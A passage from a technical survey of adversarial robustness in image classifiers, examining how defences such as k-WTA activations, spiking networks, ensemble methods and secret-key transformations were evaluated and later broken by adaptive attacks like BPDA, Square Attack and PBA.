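Training also uses gradients, taken with respect to the weights, and Xiao and colleagues argued that the discontinuities in these do little harm. In a wide enough random layer, two training images are unlikely to share any active units unless one is a scaled copy of the other. Adjusting the weights for one image then barely affects the others, and the loss summed over all images changes almost smoothly. In real networks the sets of active units overlap somewhat, but training still worked. When the target share of active units, γ, was small, the researchers started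 with a larger share and reduced it gradually.

They also argued that BPDA would fail. They knew of no smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network, and they argued that if someone found an approximation for a single layer, its errors would build up from layer to layer.

The fourth column of this table shows the robust accuracies they reported on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.031. Each is the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. The last column shows the accuracy under a later attack.

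| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Designers' attacks | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe the later attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they moved an image in a random direction, the loss stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level, even though they plotted changes to the image of at most 0.1%.

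They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the whole budget. The paper describes this as a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, although the formula it prints averages exact gradients. The usual estimate from differences, with M perturbations in pairs of opposite sign, is

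$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j,y)-L(x-\delta_j,y)\big]\,\delta_j$$

where σ is the standard deviation. The choice matters because differences register the jumps and exact gradients do not. If the loss is 0 whenever a pixel is below 0.5 and 1 whenever it is above, the exact gradient is zero on both sides, and so is any average of such gradients. But a perturbation that takes the pixel above 0.5 and its opposite that takes it below differ in loss by 1, which tells the attacker to raise the pixel. This also answers the objection to BPDA, because the attacker treats the network as a single function and needs no stand-in for any layer.

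The attack takes two million evaluations per image, but it removed almost all of both networks' robustness. It also showed that k-WTA had made adversarial training ineffective, whereas the same training with ReLU keeps over 40% accuracy. PGD could not reliably find adversarial examples for the k-WTA network during training, so the network never learned to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way, though less severely.

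Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences in their study. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have discontinuous activations for a different reason. They imitate the brief electrical pulses of brain cells, which can save energy on suitable hardware. Each unit has a potential V that leaks away over time and rises with its input. When V passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike, which is always 1, and V returns to zero. In a common version,

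$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + (1-\lambda)\,I(t+1)$$

where I is the input and λ sets how much of the old potential remains.

With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 1.6, the potential is 0.8 after one step and 1.2 after two. The unit then spikes and resets. Over four steps it outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. An input of 1.62 produces the same spikes, so the true gradient is zero.

Researchers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth function that plays the same role as the stand-in in BPDA. One popular choice, based on the arctangent, is

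$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

where u is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α sets the sharpness. A sharp curve is closer to the true step but vanishes quickly. At u = 0.5, the slope is 0.29 for α = 2 and only 0.04 for α = 20. Over many layers, such small factors multiply to almost nothing.

An attacker can choose any surrogate gradient, including one the defender did not use in training. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven and found that the choice strongly affected the success of white-box attacks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the training surrogate can give a false sense of security, and tries several surrogates in turn until one succeeds.

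Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, went further and adjusted the surrogate to each unit, time step and image as the attack runs. They measure how much a surrogate vanishes by the share of its area that lies closer to the threshold than u does:

$$G(u) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(s)\,ds$$

G is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. They proved that the average of G stays below a chosen limit A if the surrogate's sharpness, α, is at most ω divided by the unit's average distance from the threshold, where ω is a constant that depends on A. For the arctangent surrogate and A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. Setting α to its upper limit gives α ≈ 6 for a unit that is typically 0.5 away from its threshold and α ≈ 31 for one that is typically 0.1 away. Each unit therefore has the sharpest surrogate that still gives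 the attacker a usable slope.

Even with these gradients, PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues also designed a version with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel. They tested the combined attack on adversarially trained spiking networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and a dataset of event-camera recordings. It succeeded substantially more often than earlier methods, and they concluded that the robustness of current spiking networks had been "significantly overestimated". Adversarial training with a poor surrogate has the same weakness as adversarial training with k-WTA, since the attack used in training may miss many adversarial examples.

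*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues the opposite. Some of its spiking networks did about as well as several leading defences, despite having no added defence. The paper attributes this to sparse input gradients, in which most entries are zero, and checks the size of the gradients to rule out masking. That check is not enough because these are surrogate gradients. The paper names the arctangent surrogate as one source of the sparsity, and an attacker can replace the surrogate without changing the network. To show that their robustness is genuine, the networks would have to withstand attacks that use the adjustable surrogate.

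The training method can also hide gradients. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studied networks trained by passing errors back through random matrices rather than by ordinary backpropagation. It found that gradients from those matrices are of little use to an attacker, and took gradients from a separate surrogate model instead.

### A smooth front end that stops PGD

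Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that making a layer differentiable does not guarantee reliable testing. The re-test of BaRT had recommended differentiable layers for this purpose, and a layer with exact derivatives should avoid the problems above.

They put a standard denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. It is fully convolutional and has a skip connection, which passes the image straight to the output so that the network only has to learn a correction r(x):

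$$g(x) = x + r(x)$$

Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow. The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD examples, for at most one epoch (one pass through the data) and at a tiny learning rate of about 10⁻⁶. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the results under attack were remarkable. The budgets here are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet:

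| Network | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | – |
| The same with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 83% | 0% | – | 18% | – |
| The same with front end | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

The BPDA attack used the gradient of the bare classifier, because the front end's output g(x) is close to its input x. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did about as well with the front end as without it, so the front end had hidden the adversarial examples from gradient attacks but removed almost none of them.

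A small correction can mislead an attacker if its slope is steep. Suppose r(x) = 0.001 sin(5000x) for a single pixel. The correction never exceeds 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, but the slope of g(x) = x + r(x) is 1 + 5 cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6. The slope is negative at about 44% of points, and there the gradient sends the attacker in the wrong direction even though it is exact. The trained front end may work similarly. It was trained to resist PGD, and misdirecting PGD probably takes a smaller change to the layer than removing perturbations does.

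Square Attack reveals the single model's weakness, but a little randomness hinders the attack. Boytsov and colleagues built a system that picks one of three such models at random for each query. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this system kept 74% accuracy under Square Attack and 70% under a combination of Square Attack and AutoAttack's gradient attacks with EOT. BPDA, however, reduced its accuracy to 3%.

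The effect was even larger when the classifiers were adversarially trained first. With a training budget of 2/255, the random system had 94.4% clean accuracy and 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The latter figure is well above the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, although randomised models are not eligible for that leaderboard. Accuracy fell to 18.2% when the attacker made adversarial examples on the bare classifiers and transferred them to the full system.

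With a training budget of 8/255, a single model with the front end kept 82.6% accuracy under the gradient attacks, 60.8% once Square Attack was added, and 43.6% under the transfer attack. The last figure is close to what Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training alone in their early experiments. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it gives no reason to think the front end contributed to the remaining robustness.

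Boytsov and colleagues proposed the layer to show how far an automatic test can go wrong on a model with exact gradients, not as a defence. Their results are relevant to DRIFT, whose learned filters are also differentiable. DRIFT held up much better under BPDA, but its differentiability is not evidence that the gradient attacks on it were effective.

### Classifying the weights of a fitted network

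A weight-space classifier never reads the pixels directly. For each image, the system fits a small network F that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its brightness, then classifies the image from the fitted parameters:

$$\theta^*(x) = \arg\min_\theta \|F_\theta - x\|, \qquad \text{prediction} = M\big(\theta^*(x)\big)$$

In the image experiments in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025), all images shared most of the parameters of F. The system fitted only 512 numbers per image, in ten optimisation steps, and a simple classifier M took those numbers as input. An attacker who wants exact gradients has to backpropagate through the ten steps, much as an attacker on Defense-GAN has to backpropagate through its search.

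Shor and colleagues expected the fitting to remove some perturbations, because such networks learn broad shapes before fine detail. They wrote several attacks for these systems, including one that backpropagates through all ten fitting steps and another that runs all ten but backpropagates in two segments of five. They later added the BPDA attack. The classifiers had no adversarial training.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | Full backpropagation | In segments | AutoAttack | BPDA |
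|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4/256 | 97.6% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 9.5% |
| MNIST, 32/256 | 97.6% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 44.0% | 7.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | 89.1% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 16.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 | 89.1% | 48.0% | 34.1% | 5.0% | 15.9% |

Cutting the backward pass into segments made the gradients less exact but the attack stronger at the larger budget. Shor and colleagues attribute this to gradients vanishing over the full sequence of steps. They take the BPDA results as evidence that most of the apparent robustness comes from gradient masking rather than an absence of adversarial examples.

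They still regard the accuracy under BPDA as much higher than that of ordinary classifiers. This is hard to accept for MNIST, where guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, AutoAttack had already reduced accuracy to 5.0% at the larger budget, so the 15.9% is not the worst case.

The BPDA figures are also odd. Robust accuracy usually falls steadily as the budget grows, but here it collapses at four brightness steps and barely changes when the budget is eight times as large. It is also unclear how the researchers used the identity as a stand-in for the layer, which turns 784 pixel values into 512 numbers. The collapse at small budgets therefore needs an independent check. The evidence for masking at large budgets is stronger because the AutoAttack results also support it.

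### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a defence inspired by the small movements of the human eye. It makes four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and adds random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them, and the network classifies the stack as a single input.

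The defence also collects predictions from layers throughout the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones largely unaffected. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score of a class is its median or k-th highest score across the layers.

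Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the scores (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 10), and that an attacker has fooled only the third. A plain average gives 2.3 for cat and 4 for dog, so the attack succeeds. The first subtraction in CrossMax turns the scores into (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−10, 0), and the second changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins.

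The same example shows why PGD works poorly. The median for cat is a score minus itself, which stays at zero under small changes, and the median for dog comes from the second layer alone. The attacker's gradient therefore contains information about only one of the three layers at a time, and the layer it comes from changes as the attack proceeds.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% with light adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, and argued that a model with this property should be robust.

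Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and strengthened the attack step by step. They used 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
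| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when the attacker replaced CrossMax with a plain average to search for adversarial examples, then tried them on the real system. As with the skip-connection front end, the attack worked best with gradients from a simpler model. The network had recognisable features and still failed, so those features were poor evidence of robustness.

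The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that its attack changed images by more than the allowed 8/255. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit relative to the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and could in principle reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected figures. They now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

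Fort maintains that the defence is still meaningfully robust. With a stronger model that combines predictions from all 54 layers of its network, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the budget. That is less than half the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. When a lecture audience was shown two attacked images, most people chose the same labels as the network, road for a house and mountain for the sea. But the audience had only a few classes to choose from, and two images are too few to show how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their own perturbations resembled the new class.

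The highest claimed figures, 78% and 51% with adversarial training, remain unchecked. Zhang and colleagues could not test those networks because neither the models nor their training code was public.

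## Does keeping part of the layer secret make it safer?

BPDA and EOT both require the attacker to run the hardening layer forwards. If the layer depends on a secret number, which cryptographers call a key, an attacker who has the code and the classifier's weights but not the key cannot do this.

According to *Sitatapatra* (2019), the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. LLE-DNN was designed to follow this principle and keeps nothing secret, although the principle allows a secret key. Blind pre-processing instead relied on hiding its design, which is known as security through obscurity. A defender whose key leaks can draw another at random and retrain the classifier, but one whose design leaks needs a new design.

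*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, accepts a small secret if the defender can easily replace it, an attacker cannot extract it, and there is good reason to expect it to stay secret. A fixed secret vector added to a network's outputs would not qualify, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm, and query the system.

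A secret key should ensure that an attacker who knows everything else, including the weights, does no better than one who can only send in images and read the answers. Even a perfect key can't make the system safer than it is against this second attacker.

### Shuffling pixels with a key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) was an early argument for using a secret key, so that the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. Its method shuffled the pixels of the whole image, which destroys most of what a classifier relies on. In a later comparison, the method reached only 65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

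That comparison comes from AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They divided the image into small blocks and applied the same keyed change to each one, so the overall layout survives. They tried three changes:

- Pixel shuffling puts the values in each block into a new order. A colour block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values, which allows 48!, or about 10⁶¹, orders.
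- Bit flipping turns half the values into their negatives, so x becomes 1 − x. The key determines which half.
- FFX encryption replaces half the values using a scrambled table that a cipher produces.

Pixel shuffling and bit flipping are differentiable and invertible for anyone who has the key, so any protection they give has to come from keeping the key secret.

With 4-by-4 blocks on CIFAR-10, the FFX version had 92.3% clean accuracy and 91.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. But the PGD attacker used a wrong key. The "black-box" attackers also queried the model with their own keys, so they never saw the target system's outputs, which ordinary users of an online service do see.

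AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to find the key, assuming that the attacker had the weights. The search starts from a random pattern, swaps two entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier becomes more accurate on a batch of images. Against bit flipping, PGD with the resulting pattern succeeded 78% of the time, although there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible patterns. The search works because a nearly correct pattern gives nearly correct answers, so the attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer, which a good cipher would prevent. With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, which they also tested, bit flipping has only 924 patterns, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

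The same search barely helped against the other two versions, with success rates of 3.7% for pixel shuffling and 3.3% for FFX.

### Learning a way round the key

An attacker can defeat pixel shuffling without finding the key. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, introduced an attack called parametric bypass approximation (PBA). It assumes, as AprilPyone and Kiya did, that the attacker has the classifier's weights. The attacker freezes them, puts a new layer h in front of the classifier f in place of the secret one, and trains h on ordinary labelled images until f classifies them correctly:

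$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(h_\psi(x)),\,y)\big]$$

ψ stands for the weights of h. The attacker can then run PGD on f(h(x)), which is differentiable throughout, and submit the results to the real system.

Suppose images have two pixels, f subtracts the second value from the first, and the secret layer swaps the pixels. The defended system then computes x₂ − x₁. The attacker can learn from labelled images that the score should be positive when x₂ is larger. A bypass can produce such a score by swapping the pixels or by changing the sign of both. Changing the signs works because (−x₁) − (−x₂) is also x₂ − x₁. Both bypasses give the correct gradient, (−1, 1), so the attacker doesn't need to know which layer the defender used.

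The attack on pixel shuffling with 4-by-4 blocks used a single linear layer for h, applied to one block at a time, which can represent any shuffle. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 0% at 8/255. Rusu and colleagues did not attack the FFX version. A linear bypass cannot reproduce a scrambled table, but it might still succeed by using only the half of each block's values that FFX leaves unchanged.

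### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues designed a harder layer to imitate, called Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC). Like the weight-space classifiers, it fits a small network to every image, but it passes on the network's activations instead of its weights:

1. The key, a 64-bit number, seeds a random number generator. This sets the initial weights of a small network Φ, which takes the coordinates p of a pixel and returns its colour.
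2. The system fits Φ to the image by gradient descent on the reconstruction error below, using the pixels in an order that also depends on the key. It stops after ten passes, before the fit is exact.
3. For each pixel, the system records the activations of the 256 units in the middle one of Φ's five hidden layers.
4. The classifier receives these 256 numbers per pixel instead of three colour values.

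$$L(\varphi, x) = \sum_{p} \big\|\Phi_\varphi(p) - x(p)\big\|_2^2$$

φ stands for the weights of Φ. The same key gives the same starting weights for every image, so a classifier can learn what the activations mean. Changing the key changes the activations for a given image. The transformation takes about as much computation as the large classifier that follows it.

With the correct key, the system classified 93.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on 100 images each, accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%. Guessing a key is therefore a poor way to run the system. Some information still gets through with the wrong key, since 30% is well above the 10% expected by chance.

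They then attacked the system without the key. Each figure below counts an image as correct only if it survived all the attacks they ran from that source:

| Source of the adversarial examples | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| Ten LINAC copies with other keys | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Ten simplified copies, using BPDA | 51.2% | 71.9% |
| A network adversarially trained for l2 | 39.2% | 71.9% |
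| All 23 transfer sources together | 37.0% | 68.4% |
| PBA | 35.3% | 61.2% |

BPDA works on the simplified copies because they use the last layer of Φ, which outputs an approximation of the original picture. The adversarially trained network did even better at the l-infinity budget, with no adjustment for LINAC.

For PBA, the bypass was a single convolutional layer. With it, the classifier reached 95.4% accuracy on clean images, slightly better than with the real LINAC layer, but PGD reduced that accuracy to 0%. The classifier therefore has no robustness of its own, and the remaining 35.3% accuracy depends on how far the bypass differs from the secret layer. A larger bypass might strengthen the attack, as might combining PBA with the 23 other networks. Even at 35.3%, LINAC is less robust than the early adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy at the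 same budget with nothing hidden. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that their classifier is robust.

### Queries to the real system

These LINAC tests did not let the attacker query the defended system. Square Attack ran on the copies and the bypass, and the attacker transferred the results. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, show how much this can matter. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 images with keyed pixel shuffling and tested them at 8/255. The gradient attack had no key, while Square Attack used the system's own scores:

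| System | No attack | Gradient attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| One keyed network | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of four keyed networks | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Average of three or four, chosen at random | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

A single key gives no protection against query-based attacks, since the keyed network resists them no better than the ordinary one. The attacker never has to run the layer because the service runs it on every image submitted.

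The last row looks much better because the system chooses networks at random. Averaged over those choices, its scores equal those of the fixed average in the row above. Unless queries were strictly limited, an attacker who averaged the responses to repeated queries would get closer to the conditions under which Square Attack left 1.5%. Iijima and colleagues tested only the four attacks in AutoAttack, which include neither this averaging nor PBA.

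*Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (2023) tested a similar system with four keys. Gradient attacks failed when the attacker knew none of the keys or only one. When the attacker knew all four, choosing networks at random made almost no difference.

### A layer whose parameters nobody can read

A key in a computer's memory is vulnerable to anyone who breaks into that computer. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, stored the secret in a physical object. Their optical co-processor shines light through a material that scatters it, and a sensor measures the brightness of the result. In effect, it multiplies the input by a large random matrix U and squares the size of each output:

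$$m = |Ux|^2$$

The device's input x is a list of ones and zeros, so the layer before the device has to round its outputs. The entries of the random matrix U are complex numbers from a known distribution, but their values depend on the material and are not stored anywhere. The defender can switch to another random matrix and retrain only the classifier behind it.

Even the defender cannot backpropagate through U, which complicates training. Cappelli and colleagues trained the layers after the device with ordinary backpropagation. For the layers before it, they used direct feedback alignment, which multiplies the error at the network's output by a fixed random matrix B, unrelated to U. They took the result as the gradient at the layer just before the device and backpropagated from there as usual.

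Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct. The error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If a unit's row of B is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), its signal is 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.61, and training lowers the unit's output for this image. The signal is arbitrary but always follows the same rule, and the later layers can adapt to the features it produces. The trained network had about the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one.

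Cappelli and colleagues attacked this network with PGD in two ways. The first used the random error signal as the gradient. The second used BPDA, replacing the rounding with a smooth function and U with a new random matrix. Under attack, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. BPDA was no more effective than the random signal.

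Neither attack tests the secret well. The random signal shows how training adjusts the earlier layers, which may have little to do with how a pixel affects the output. A new random matrix is unrelated to U, so it should give almost useless directions. PBA, which appeared a year later, would have been a better choice because it learns a replacement from the classifier's behaviour.

An attacker with access to the device can also measure U. The fastest known method recovers a matrix of about 100,000 by 10,000 entries with a relative error of 32% in 72 minutes, or 8% in 19 hours. Cappelli and colleagues consider this too imprecise. But if the errors are random, an estimate with 32% error still has the right sign for about 90% of the entries, and attacks can succeed with much less accurate gradients. Two other obstacles are more convincing than the measurement error. The largest matrices would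 need 8 terabytes of storage, and the defender might replace the matrix before the attacker has finished measuring it.

An attacker using queries again doesn't need the secret. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the best query attack fooled an ordinary network on every image the network had originally classified correctly. With a simulated version of the optical layer, the attack succeeded on 70% of these images for CIFAR-10 and 76% for CIFAR-100. The researchers credit this gain in robustness to the combination of rounding and random projection, since the secrecy of U can't explain it. Rounding is known to make such searches harder, so the result may be weak evidence about whether adversarial examples remain.

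### Rounding to secret primes

A more recent proposal, *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), uses a secret to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drops the decimals, and rounds to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether to round down or up. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The pixel is then set to 0.37 if its bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1. A change from 0.38 to 0.385 has no effect, because both become 38.

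The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours twice, once by comparing the network's internal features and once by comparing the rounded images. It then compares the two sets of neighbours by distance and class label, and a small classifier uses the differences to flag adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation should change the network's features a lot but the rounded image only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was about 98% against PGD and AutoAttack.

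The adaptive attacker knows the whole system except the vector of secret bits, b, and averages over guesses at it:

$$\max_x\; \ell(f(x),y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big]$$

The first term is the classifier's loss. C measures how far the new image x is from the original x₀, both in the network's features and in features of the rounded image. λ weights this penalty. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets.

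The secret seems to hide very little. With k = 4, neighbouring primes in the relevant range are at most 36 apart, so the secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness step. An attacker who guesses every bit at random gets nearly the same rounded image as the defender. With k = 8, the secret bit changes a pixel by at most about two millionths, yet detection accuracy is practically the same for every k from 3 to 8. This suggests that neither the primes nor the secret bits contribute much to detection. However, Kaul and colleagues report that ordinary uniform rounding does far worse, at 62% compared with 94%, which is hard to explain if both methods used equally fine steps.

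The attack also seems weak for a reason unrelated to the secret. The classifier determines the class from its internal features, so the attacker has to change those features to change the class, but C penalises changing them. An attack on the detector's own score would avoid this conflict. In both adaptive attacks, the attacker lacks the secret bits, so the results do not show how much detection accuracy depends on keeping them secret. An attacker who can see which images the detector flags could also search for ones that pass.

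### When is a secret a fair assumption?

The case for a secret key is straightforward when the provider hosts the model. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) proposes storing the layer's key securely on the provider's server, as online services already do with passwords and signing keys. An attacker sees only the model's outputs, and the provider can replace the key by retraining the model.

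But a provider can also keep an ordinary network's weights on the server, which likewise limits the attacker to queries. The key adds protection only if it makes those queries less useful or protects the system after the weights have leaked. The pixel-shuffling key did neither, since Square Attack defeated the keyed network using queries and PBA defeated it using the weights. An intruder who can copy the weights may well find the key stored with them, which is the problem the optical device was meant to solve.

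The case for keys is stronger when a company sells many devices. If all of them run the same classifier, an adversarial example that works on one works on all. *Sitatapatra* builds a different key into each network to stop adversarial examples made for one system from working on systems with other keys. It accepts that someone with access to one system can still make adversarial examples for that system by observing its inputs and outputs.

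*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) tested this idea with pixel shuffling. Each classifier started from the same public network, and the attacker made adversarial examples on a copy with a guessed key. Fully retrained classifiers kept between 80% and 81% accuracy at a budget of about 4/255. When the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, accuracy fell to 52% with the smallest blocks and 0.7% with the largest. They suspect that LoRA did not fully adapt the network to the key. Examples made on the public network, without a key, were slightly more effective against the fully retrained classifiers, so the guessed-key attack was probably not the strongest available. The researchers also caution against comparing these figures directly with those for adversarial training, which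 keeps nothing secret from the attacker.

Four tests would separate a useful secret from a merely inconvenient one:

- **Run the same attack with and without the correct key.** The difference is what the key adds against that attack. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) did this and found much higher accuracy when the attacker had a different key. However, the length of the key made little difference, even though the shortest one that encrypts anything has only one possible value. The test therefore measured the effect of a wrong key, and not how hard it would be to find the right one.
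- **Query the real system, with the correct key inside it.** The attacker should be free to repeat queries and average the answers, and an undefended network should face the same attack for comparison.
- **Give the attacker the weights but not the key.** PBA and the search that improves a guessed key step by step both belong here. If they do better than queries alone, the weights reveal enough to get round the secret.
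- **Attack one device with its correct key, then try the results on devices with other keys.** This tests the claim about many devices directly, and is harder to pass than a test in which the attacker has only a guessed key and a copy.

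## Does discarding information make a classifier more robust?

A layer that discards information can make adversarial examples harder to find or change which ones exist. To separate the two effects, suppose the attacker can try every perturbation within the budget. The attacker then needs no gradient, so gradient masking cannot raise robust accuracy.

Rounding can help or harm robustness. If a layer rounds each pixel value down to the nearest tenth, changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.52 has no effect, because both become 0.5. But changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.49 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.4, so the layer amplifies a change of 0.01 to 0.1. An attacker who knows the layer can concentrate on pixels close to a rounding boundary.

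### A fixed layer cannot raise the ceiling

Let h be any classifier that takes g(x) as its input. Then f(x) = h(g(x)) is a classifier that takes x. The two give the same answer for every image and every perturbation, so they have the same robust accuracy, A. The best classifier on x must therefore be at least as robust as the best classifier on g(x):

$$\max_h A(h\circ g)\;\le\;\max_f A(f)$$

A classifier that reads the raw image could do the rounding itself. If g is invertible, the two sides are equal, because a classifier on g(x) can first undo g. The proof also covers random layers, if classifiers on x may use randomness too.

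This ceiling applies to all possible classifiers, including ones that nobody knows how to train. A layer can still help training find a better classifier, and there is room for improvement. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computed the lowest loss that any classifier could have under attack on several datasets. Existing robust training methods fell short of that optimum at larger attack budgets.

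A suitable projection limits how far a perturbation can move the classifier's input. Suppose a layer measures an image of 3,072 values along one direction of length 1. If the direction weights all the values equally, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can move the output by 1.74. If it weights only 100 of them equally and ignores the rest, the output can move by 0.31. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves that, for Gaussian data, the chance that an attack flips the label is at most proportional to the distance that the projection lets a perturbation travel. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary PCA with a sparse version, whose directions use few pixels, and derives exact robustness certificates for linear classifiers on the sparse features. The direction must also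 separate the classes for the classifier to be accurate.

### Collisions put a limit on every later classifier

Suppose the images u and v have different labels, and an attacker can move u to u′ and v to v′, both within the budget, so that g(u′) = g(v′). Any classifier placed after g then receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the two images.

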